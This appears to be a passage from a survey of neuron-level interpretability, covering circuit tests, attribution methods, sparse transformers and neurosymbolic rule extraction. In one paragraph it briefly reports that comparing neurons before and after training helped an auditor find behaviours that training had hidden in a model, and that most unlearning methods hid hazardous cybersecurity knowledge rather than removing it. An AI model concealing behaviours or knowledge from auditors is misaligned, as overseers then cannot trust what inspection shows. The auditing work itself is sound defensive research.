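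Gerstner and Schütze studied a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector closely matches "again". In about 68 percent of cases, the gate was positive and the input negative, so the neuron lowered the score of "again". The strongest of these activations usually came just before another adverb, such as "meanwhile" or "instead". In 17 percent of cases, both were negative, which makes their product positive, so the neuron raised the score of "again". The strongest of these activations came where "again" was a likely next word, often after "once". The other two combinations showed no obvious pattern. Double-negative activations tend to be small, so a tool that records only a neuron's largest activations would have missed the one case in which this neuron's role was clear. Double-negative activations may also matter more widely, since Tigges and colleagues report using them to restore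 reasoning in a model from which weak activations had been removed.

An output vector can also point partly towards several concepts at once, although Shone and Dunlap rarely found a neuron that added two unrelated ones. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If the meaning changed from layer to layer, researchers would need a different dictionary for each one.

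### The neurons behind a verb

An output vector shows which way a neuron can push, but not whether the push matters for a particular answer. To find out, researchers look for a circuit, a small set of units that can produce the answer largely without the rest of the network. Arora and colleagues searched for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B using a standard test of subject–verb agreement, in which the model has to continue a sentence with the right form of a verb. The test has four types of sentence:

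| Sentence so far | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | is |
| The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

In the third sentence, the noun nearest the verb is plural, but the verb has to agree with "athlete". For each type, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to choose the neurons and another 40 to test them. The sentences in a pair differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, as in "The parent" and "The parents".

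They measured performance by the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one. To test a circuit, they replaced the activation of every unit outside it with that unit's average over the dataset, then compared the result with the intact model and with a model in which every unit had its average value:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − all averaged) / (intact model − all averaged)

completeness = (circuit averaged − all averaged) / (intact model − all averaged)

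For example, suppose the logit difference is 4 in the intact model and 0.5 when everything is averaged. If the circuit alone gives 3.65, its faithfulness is 3.15/3.5 = 0.9. If averaging only the circuit leaves a difference of 0.85, its completeness is 0.35/3.5 = 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Completeness is necessary because a network may contain two mechanisms that can each choose the verb. A circuit with only one of them could be perfectly faithful, but the other would still choose the verb after researchers averaged the circuit.

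Testing every possible set of neurons is out of the question, so Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by attribution, an estimate of how much each one contributes to the answer:

attribution = change in activation × gradient

The change is the difference between the neuron's activations on the two sentences of a pair. The gradient is the rate at which the logit difference changes as the activation changes. If a neuron's activation is 3 on "The parents" and 1 on "The parent", and the gradient is 0.2, its attribution is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

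A gradient measured at one point can be misleading because a network's response is curved. Integrated gradients, the usual remedy, averages the gradient at several points between the two activations. In this case there are ten points, and each requires a separate backward pass through the model. A newer method called RelP needs only one pass. It treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a number that is fixed for a given input. For instance, when a gate is 2, Swish multiplies it by 0.88, so RelP uses 0.88 as a constant. This simplification affects only the ranking of neurons, because the researchers tested the chosen neurons in the unmodified model.

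With RelP, about 200 neurons out of 458,752 at each token gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, counting a neuron separately at each token position. With integrated gradients, circuits made of neurons had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of sparse autoencoder features, but with RelP they were about the same size. Using neurons also avoids the autoencoders' reconstruction errors. RelP also worked better than integrated gradients when the researchers supplied only the original sentences, which is closer to real use because matched pairs are rarely available.

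The connections between neurons were harder to reduce to a small set. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80 percent faithfulness. A person could look through 200 neurons in a day or two, but 100,000 connections would take much longer.

### Activations and outputs

The hundredfold advantage of hidden activations over MLP outputs, mentioned at the start, comes from these experiments. The down projection multiplies the 14,336 hidden activations by W₂ to produce 4,096 outputs. Each neuron's output vector generally has many non-zero entries, so a single active neuron changes many outputs. A circuit made of outputs therefore has to include most of the outputs that the neuron changed, while a circuit made of neurons can include the neuron as one unit.

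Because the nonlinear function acts on hidden neurons one at a time, they form what Arora and colleagues call a privileged basis, a set of coordinates that the architecture singles out. The outputs do not form such a basis, because we could in principle rotate their coordinates, replacing each one with a mixture of them all, and adjust the later weights to match. The model would give the same answers, although every coordinate would mean something else. Little in training therefore pushes an individual output toward a meaning of its own.

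This also helps explain why neurons had a poor reputation. Earlier circuit studies had judged neurons by comparing autoencoder features with MLP outputs.

### From Dallas to Austin

A model can choose between "is" and "are" without working out any intermediate facts. To study reasoning in steps, Arora and colleagues used 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model can answer this one by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling that the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had already found these steps in a different model, using features identified by a second network they had trained.

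For the Dallas question, the researchers used attribution to pick out 257 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Using Choi and colleagues' automatic descriptions, they selected 23 with particularly meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups in the Anthropic study. They tested the groups by steering, multiplying each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Steering any group except "state" could change the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named another state's capital.

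The researchers could sometimes change the model's answer by steering a single neuron. The most influential neuron in the "say a capital" group has the description "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". By changing its activation, they could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of the 50 questions. This is further evidence against Huang and colleagues' doubts about single neurons. But the researchers had picked the 23 neurons because their labels made sense, and the other 234 in the Dallas circuit remain largely unexplained.

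Shone and Dunlap came to a similar view of facts in general. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated the sorting and labelling. Its system gives each neuron two profiles, one for how much each earlier token contributed to the neuron's activation and one for how much the neuron contributed to the logit of each likely answer. It then groups neurons with similar profiles of both kinds. Using both matters because neurons with similar causes often have opposite effects, which would partly cancel out if the neurons were steered together. A language model then describes each profile separately. For eight groups in the capitals task, these descriptions predicted causes about as well as human ones (an average correlation of 0.77 against 0.78) and predicted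 effects better (0.81 against 0.65).

The same study shows that looking only at the token where a neuron fires can easily miss the neuron's role. Outside the first three layers, the eight preceding tokens were not enough to explain a neuron's activation well. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction had fired at an earlier token than the one where the model made the prediction. Its effect had to travel through attention and later neurons, so its output vector alone would not be enough to determine what it did.

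### Strong activations and modes

We learn little about the rest of a model from a circuit for one kind of question. Tigges and colleagues studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as a whole. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the chosen experts to zero, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They chose these activations separately for each token, and a neuron that is dispensable in a recipe may be among the most strongly activated in a legal contract, so the result does not mean that 92.2 percent of the neurons are useless.

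Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Tigges and colleagues therefore studied these to find out how many different functions each neuron has. For each extreme activation, they traced which earlier neurons had caused it and which later neurons it affected. They counted activations with similar causes and effects as one mode. One neuron, for example, has a main mode related to Colorado and a rare one related to tornadoes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others, which broadly agrees with Cammarata's estimate for an earlier Qwen model.

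Counting modes avoids some of the arguments about whether two texts are "related", because the count depends on what the network does with them. It still requires some judgement. The two uses of the "John" neuron have different causes but the same effect, so they count as one mode or two depending on how much weight the grouping gives to causes and to effects.

The researchers then had AI agents write descriptions of neurons by running experiments on them, and tested the descriptions in three ways:

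- A language model with access to the description judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these into the network in place of the real ones recovered 73 percent of the damage that could be repaired after ablating the neuron.
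- An agent used the description to write new text, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The second figure, 73 percent, is measured against the best possible repair under the test's conditions, which may not remove all the loss that ablation added. If ablation raised the loss by 10 units and the best repair would remove 8 of them, the simulation removed about 5.8. This is still a more demanding test than a correlation, because an accurate activation counts for more where the model depends on it.

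The 95 percent accuracy is easier to achieve than it sounds. Random text rarely contains near misses, such as other towns, so the description "towns" might score well for a neuron that responds only to university towns. If a neuron fires rarely, a 5 percent error rate can mean that most predicted firings are wrong, as with the "buffet" neuron. The third test, like the earlier one with generated pictures, cannot rule out that the neuron also responds to other things.

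### How many neurons, and on which texts

The study by inneratom-ai, which tested 23 open models, raises doubts about the 92.2 percent figure. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8 percent, but they also left intact the shared expert that is always on in each layer. If the shared expert's neurons are counted, the model kept about 18 percent of the neurons in use. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12 percent of them to stay within the same 2.9 percent rise in loss. That share is still small, but it is about one and a half times the original 7.8 percent.

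The larger problem is the absolute number of neurons needed per token, which rises with model size even though the share falls. From the smallest to the largest model tested, the number rose twentyfold in Gemma 3, the steepest increase. It rose from 31,000 to 187,000 in Qwen3, from 45,000 to 105,000 in OLMo, and from 121,000 to 170,000 in Granite. These figures are consistent with the 200 neurons that handle a verb, because that test involves a choice between two words, while this one requires every prediction to stay nearly the same. They suggest that explaining one answer is far more realistic than explaining everything a model does at a single token.

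Mixture-of-experts models may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends an expert only words about cooking, the expert's neurons will seem selective partly because they never receive anything else. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The study did not include this check for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself, so the effect there could be weaker.

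Another objection is that results on ordinary text may not carry over to unusual inputs, such as random words, rare tokens that make models malfunction, prompts designed to defeat safety training, or patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. This matters because, as *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out, researchers study a model's internals largely to anticipate behaviour that nobody has seen before. The post suggests that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt would. The apparent meanings of BERT's neurons changed between Quora and Wikipedia, which is a reason to take this objection seriously. The results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B may still hold for unusual prompts, but an average rise in loss of 2.9 percent could hide much larger errors on a few of them.

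### Detection and steering

One practical way to test a neuron's label is to try using the neuron for something. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried neurons as detectors and for steering. A detector uses what makes a neuron fire, for example to flag harmful text. Steering adds the neuron's output vector to the residual stream to change what the model does. They chose the neurons with a Claude agent or a similarity search, based on the texts that activated them most strongly, their automatic descriptions and a readout of their output vectors.

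| Use | Compared with | Result for neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting harmful text | keyword or similarity search | generally better |
| Detecting harmful text | classifiers trained on labelled examples | usually worse |
| Steering behaviour | trained steering methods | about equal |

Neurons may do relatively better at steering because a steering vector only has to push the model in the right direction, whereas a detector has to respond to every form of harmful text and to nothing else. A classifier can combine many neurons and be trained to reduce its errors, but someone has to collect and label the examples first.

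Shone and Dunlap also compared individual neurons before and after further training. The comparison helped an auditor find behaviours that the training had hidden in a model. It also suggested that most of the methods they tested for making models forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. A label based only on what makes a neuron fire would help little here, because a model can still recognise a subject after it stops talking about it.

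### Training neurons to have fewer connections

All these studies analyse models that nobody designed to be readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI in which each neuron has only a few connections. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections is less able to take part in unrelated tasks, and spreading a concept over many neurons would take up many of the few connections available.

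The models learned from Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed everything outside it at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same prediction loss.

One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit depends on two neurons in the first MLP layer. One is positive for both single and double opening marks, so it detects that a quotation has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where its sign determines which mark the model produces. The sign of the second neuron's activation thus has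 a definite meaning, but it distinguishes double from single marks rather than true from false. The components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the task uses nine.

In another circuit, meaning depends on the size of a number. To decide whether to close one list or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and treats a high average as a sign of nested lists. With two open brackets, the average falls from 0.25 over eight tokens to 0.05 over forty, so Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would confuse the model, and they did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. testingthewaters asks for this kind of prediction about untried inputs, which a list of the texts that activate a neuron would be unlikely to provide.

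*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights rather than neurons and finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model.

Gao and colleagues describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They had difficulty keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They have begun to train sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with components that translate between the two, but those results are preliminary. Sparsity also doesn't guarantee that a unit has a single meaning, since some units in the circuits responded to other things elsewhere in the training text.

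A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits but found faults in the method used to extract them. The method could find a circuit of about 30 units even for a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's with "when". The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about ten. Some units also played different roles in the extracted circuit and the original model. One distinguished questions from other sentences only in the circuit, so a label based on the circuit would have been wrong about the model.

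The replication also tested circuits on new kinds of sentence. In prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", to match the first name. The search for circuits used only prompts in which the two names had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Many of the circuits did this and failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 in those cases, so it must have used a different method. These experiments set the removed units to zero, and setting them to their average values instead might have given larger but more faithful circuits.

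A commenter on the replication suspects, without having checked, that recent work on neurons has a similar weakness. When researchers remove many units, the effects of important ones can cancel out and leave the answer correct. The commenter recommends removing random subsets, or subsets chosen to disrupt the circuit as much as possible, to see whether it still works. This problem probably affects Arora and colleagues' results less, because they ranked neurons by attribution instead of searching directly for the smallest set that gave the right answers. The replication makes the same point about attribution methods in general, but adds that someone should test it.

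## From labelled neurons to logical rules

Once researchers have found a circuit, they still have to work out how its units combine to produce an answer. If the neurons have labels, they can write the combination as an if-then rule, such as "it is a bathroom if there is a bathtub and no bed". Rule extraction is the search for such rules in a trained network. It reverses KBANN's encoding of rules into a network, and one of the best-known early methods was designed for KBANN's networks.

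### At least two of these three

Towell and Shavlik treated every neuron in a trained network as either on or off. A neuron is then on whenever the weights of its active inputs add up to more than its threshold, so each neuron amounts to a rule about its inputs. Listing every set of inputs whose combined weight exceeds the threshold gives the rule, but the number of possible sets doubles with each extra input. Even with limits on the search, this approach produced 322 rules on average for the promoter task.

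Many of these rules were variations on one pattern, in which any few conditions from a group were enough. The M-of-N method looks for that pattern directly and writes rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions are true". It has six steps:

1. Group a neuron's incoming connections by similar weight.
2. Give every connection in a group the group's average weight.
3. Drop the groups that make no difference to whether the neuron turns on.
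4. Retrain the thresholds while keeping the weights fixed.
5. Write each neuron as a rule with weighted conditions and a threshold.
6. Remove the weights from the rule where possible.

In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik give the example of a neuron with seven inputs and a threshold of 10.9. After averaging, three inputs have a weight of 6.1 and the other four have a weight of 1.1. The three inputs with the larger weight could stand for "has feathers", "has a beak" and "lays eggs".

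| Heavy conditions that are true | Sum with no light inputs | Sum with all four light inputs | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.4 | off |
| 1 | 6.1 | 10.5 | off |
| 2 | 12.2 | 16.6 | on |
| 3 | 18.3 | 22.7 | on |

The light inputs never change the result, so the method drops them and the rule becomes "at least 2 of {feathers, beak, lays eggs}". With a threshold of 10, the light inputs would matter, because one heavy input and all four light ones would turn the neuron on.

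Not every neuron simplifies this well. If replacing a rule would take more than five simpler ones, the method keeps the weights. In one set of promoter rules, nine rules replaced a network of about 3,000 connections, but five of the nine still contained weights. The rules are much easier to read than the network, although Towell and Shavlik call them "somewhat murky".

On DNA sequences that the networks had not seen, the rules were about as accurate as the networks. The researchers also tried an artificial task whose correct rules they knew. They gave KBANN five damaged versions of those rules, trained the resulting networks on examples, and extracted rules from them. In four cases they recovered the correct rules exactly, and in the fifth the extracted rules contained some useless extra conditions.

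### Fidelity and accuracy

Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the rules give the right answer. Fidelity is the share for which they give the same answer as the network, right or wrong. Suppose a network and a set of rules each sort 100 pictures into "bird" and "not a bird", and each makes 10 mistakes, so both are 90 percent accurate. If they make the same 10 mistakes, fidelity is 100 percent, but if they have no mistakes in common, it is 80 percent.

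Towell and Shavlik's rules agreed with the networks on more than 90 percent of the training examples. The table separates the examples that the networks got right from those they got wrong. Splice junctions, the subject of the second DNA task, are points where cells cut out unneeded genetic material.

| Task | Agreement when the network was right | Agreement when the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|
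| Splice junctions | 95% | 31% |
| Promoters | 98% | 10% |

The rules therefore corrected most of the networks' mistakes. Towell and Shavlik think this is because extraction removes many small weights that reflect chance features of the training data. This is useful for building a good classifier, but rules that give a different answer in nine out of ten of the networks' mistakes reveal little about why the networks made them. The second column is based on few cases because the networks made few mistakes on these examples.

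### NeSyFOLD

The M-of-N method needs a network whose neurons already have names. Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, extracted rules from ordinary image networks and named the neurons afterwards. They used the neurons, usually called filters, in the last convolutional layer of VGG16, a standard image network.

NeSyFOLD first reduces each filter's activation map to a single number, its norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared activations. It then compares the norm with a threshold for that filter:

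threshold = 0.6 × average norm + 0.7 × standard deviation of the norms

If a filter's norm averages 10 over the training pictures, with a standard deviation of 4, its threshold is 6 + 2.8 = 8.8. The filter counts as true for a picture where its norm is 9 and false for one where its norm is 8.

The result is a table with a row for each picture and a column of 0s and 1s for each filter. A program called FOLD-SE-M learns rules from this table and the category of each picture. The rules can have exceptions. They apply in order, so the first one that fits a picture determines the predicted category. A raw rule might be "bathroom if filter 54 is true and filter 3 is false".

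To replace the numbers with words, NeSyFOLD takes the ten pictures that give each filter its highest norms, from a collection in which people have labelled every pixel. It then calculates what fraction of the filter's active region each concept covers. If the scores are 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for doors and 0.1 for drawers, the filter may be named "cabinets1 door1", where the numbers distinguish it from other filters with similar names. The paper calls this score intersection over union, but it divides by the filter's region alone, which makes the score closer to precision. A filter can therefore score highly for cabinets even if it is inactive over most of the cabinets in the collection.

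The researchers tested the method on photographs of scenes, with 5,000 per category, and on 43 kinds of German traffic sign. They also retrained the networks with Elite BackProp, which concentrates each category in a few filters. The table shows some of the results from the retrained networks. Size is the total number of conditions in all the rules.

| Task | Network's accuracy | Rules' accuracy | Fidelity | Size |
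|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 97% | 92% | 93% | 12 |
| 3 kinds of room | 94% | 86% | 87% | 16 |
| 5 kinds of room | 85% | 67% | 70% | 30 |
| 10 kinds of room | 70% | 44% | 49% | 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 85% | 85% | 99 |

NeSyFOLD did better than ERIC, an earlier system of the same kind, whose rules averaged 72 percent accuracy with 211 conditions. But when the network classified ten kinds of room, NeSyFOLD's rules disagreed with it about half the time, so they could hardly explain its decisions.

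### What thresholding discards

Much of the lost accuracy comes from turning activations into true or false. Suppose a network has a "bed" neuron and a "stove" neuron with activations between 0 and 1, and chooses "bedroom" or "kitchen" according to which is higher:

| Picture | Bed | Stove | Network's answer | Values after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.99 | 0.51 | bedroom | true, true |
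| Second | 0.51 | 0.99 | kitchen | true, true |

After rounding, the two pictures have the same values, so any rules based on these values must give both pictures the same answer, which will differ from the network's answer for one of them. Rounding also exaggerates small differences, since 0.49 becomes false and 0.51 becomes true. NeSyFOLD loses information even before rounding, because an activation of 10 at one position gives the same norm as activations of 5 at four positions.

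One solution is to train the network to produce values close to 0 or 1, so that rounding changes them little. Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, assigned each category its own small set of filters. They subtracted each filter's threshold from its norm, applied a sigmoid, and penalised the network unless the result was near 1 for pictures of the filter's category and near 0 for all others. Choosing the filters at random worked better than choosing those that already responded most strongly. Without the threshold, the sigmoid could not fall below 0.5, because a norm is never negative, and the rules' average accuracy was only 61 percent.

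Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, extended the approach to vision transformers, which process patches of a picture as tokens. Their system, NeSyViT, replaces the final classifier with a layer of 128 sigmoid neurons. Training rewards similar activations for pictures of the same category and few active neurons per picture. It also uses an entropy penalty to push activations towards 0 or 1. The penalty is 0.69 for an activation of 0.51 and 0.06 for one of 0.99.

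The table gives averages over the same seven tasks. For NeSyViT, the comparison network is an ordinary vision transformer, trained separately.

| Method | Network's accuracy | Rules' accuracy | Fidelity | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeSyFOLD | 90% | 75% | 78% | 120 |
| NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp | 90% | 78% | 80% | 36 |
| Filters assigned to categories | 90% | 87% | 87% | 17 |
| Same, without training the classifier | 26% | 79% | 24% | 14 |
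| NeSyViT | 93% | 98% | not reported | 12 |

Accuracy and fidelity can differ widely, as in the fourth row. The researchers trained the filters but not the layers that normally turn the filters' output into an answer, so the network was mostly wrong. The rules used the same filters but were right 79 percent of the time, so they described the network's answers poorly.

Another variant, described in *Using Logic Programming and Kernel Grouping for Improving Interpretability* (2024), groups filters with similar activation maps before extracting rules. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) argues that convolutional networks suit rule extraction because single filters naturally detect local visual concepts.

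### Do the rules describe the network?

High fidelity does not show that a network decides by following the rules, because many different calculations could give the same answers. FOLD-SE-M searches for any short set of rules that connects the filters to the categories, without examining the layers that the rules replace.

Rules can also have high fidelity simply because both they and the network are usually right. On traffic signs, the network was right 98 percent of the time and the rules 85 percent. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right, and so agree, on 0.98 × 0.85 = 83 percent of the pictures. The reported fidelity of 85 percent is barely higher, so it is weak evidence that the rules and the network work in the same way. Agreement on the network's mistakes would be better evidence, which is why Towell and Shavlik's separate figures are useful.

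The names raise a different problem, because neither accuracy nor fidelity depends on them. The program that applies the rules uses only the filters' truth values. If someone swapped the labels "bed" and "bathtub" throughout, the predictions would stay the same, but explanations using either label would be wrong. A rule with more labels is also more likely to contain a wrong one. If each of four labels has an 80 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, all four are right only 41 percent of the time.

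NeSyViT shows that this can happen in a very accurate system. For bedrooms, bathrooms and kitchens, three rules were 99 percent accurate:

- It is a bedroom if "bed" is true.
- Otherwise, it is a bathroom if "water cooler, tray, refrigerator, range" is false.
- Otherwise, it is a kitchen if "refrigerator" is true.

Written this way, the rules show that the system classifies an image as a bathroom when it finds neither a bed nor a kitchen, so it might well classify a photograph of a garden as a bathroom. However, Padalkar and Gupta acknowledge that only the "bed" neuron responded clearly to one concept, while the other two responded to mixed features. They warn that some of the labels can be misleading.

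The "bed" neuron may instead stand for "bedroom", in which case the first rule only restates the system's answer. NeSyViT's training groups pictures by category, and it produced about one rule and one neuron per category, including 43 rules for the 43 traffic signs. Testing the neuron on pictures of beds in a shop and of bedrooms with no bed in view would help to show which meaning is right. The same doubt applies to filters that researchers assigned to a category in advance.

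A neuron's label is easier to check when there are only a few kinds of input. *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) describes a network that reads a three-by-three grid in which handwritten digits stand for X, O and blank. The network has three output neurons for each cell. After training, the researchers checked which kind of cell each neuron responded to, named it accordingly, and used the names in the extracted formulas. Nobody can check a "bed" neuron as completely, because nobody can list everything a photograph might show.

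### The defenders' reply

Padalkar and Gupta reply to the first objection by saying that their rules are more than a description added afterwards. In NeSyViT the rules make the final decision, and in NeSyFOLD they can replace the layers after the last convolutional one. Given the true and false values, the combined system decides by following the rules, and another program can list the conditions behind any answer. This is a good reply for someone who uses the combined system, but it doesn't help someone who keeps the original network and uses the rules to explain it. It also doesn't cover the step from pixels to true or false, where the labels can be wrong.

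Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI*, argue more broadly that extracted rules let people ask what would happen if a fact were different, intervene in the system, and put corrected knowledge back into the network. A rule that is only approximately right can still be useful for these purposes, provided that changing the network has the effect the rule predicts.

There is little evidence from interventions on this point. The M-of-N method intervenes in its third step by setting the input from each group of connections to zero on every training example and keeping the group only if this switches a neuron on or off. This shows that the remaining conditions affect the neuron, but not that their names are right. Padalkar and Gupta mention VisionLogic, a 2025 system that uses causal tests to link neurons to visual concepts. Their own experiments, like those on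 NeSyFOLD, measured accuracy and rule size and compared labels with highlighted regions of pictures. A direct test of "bedroom if bed" would edit the bed out of a photograph and check whether the neuron becomes false. It would then switch off the same neuron in the original network, using the unedited photograph, and check whether the network still answers "bedroom".
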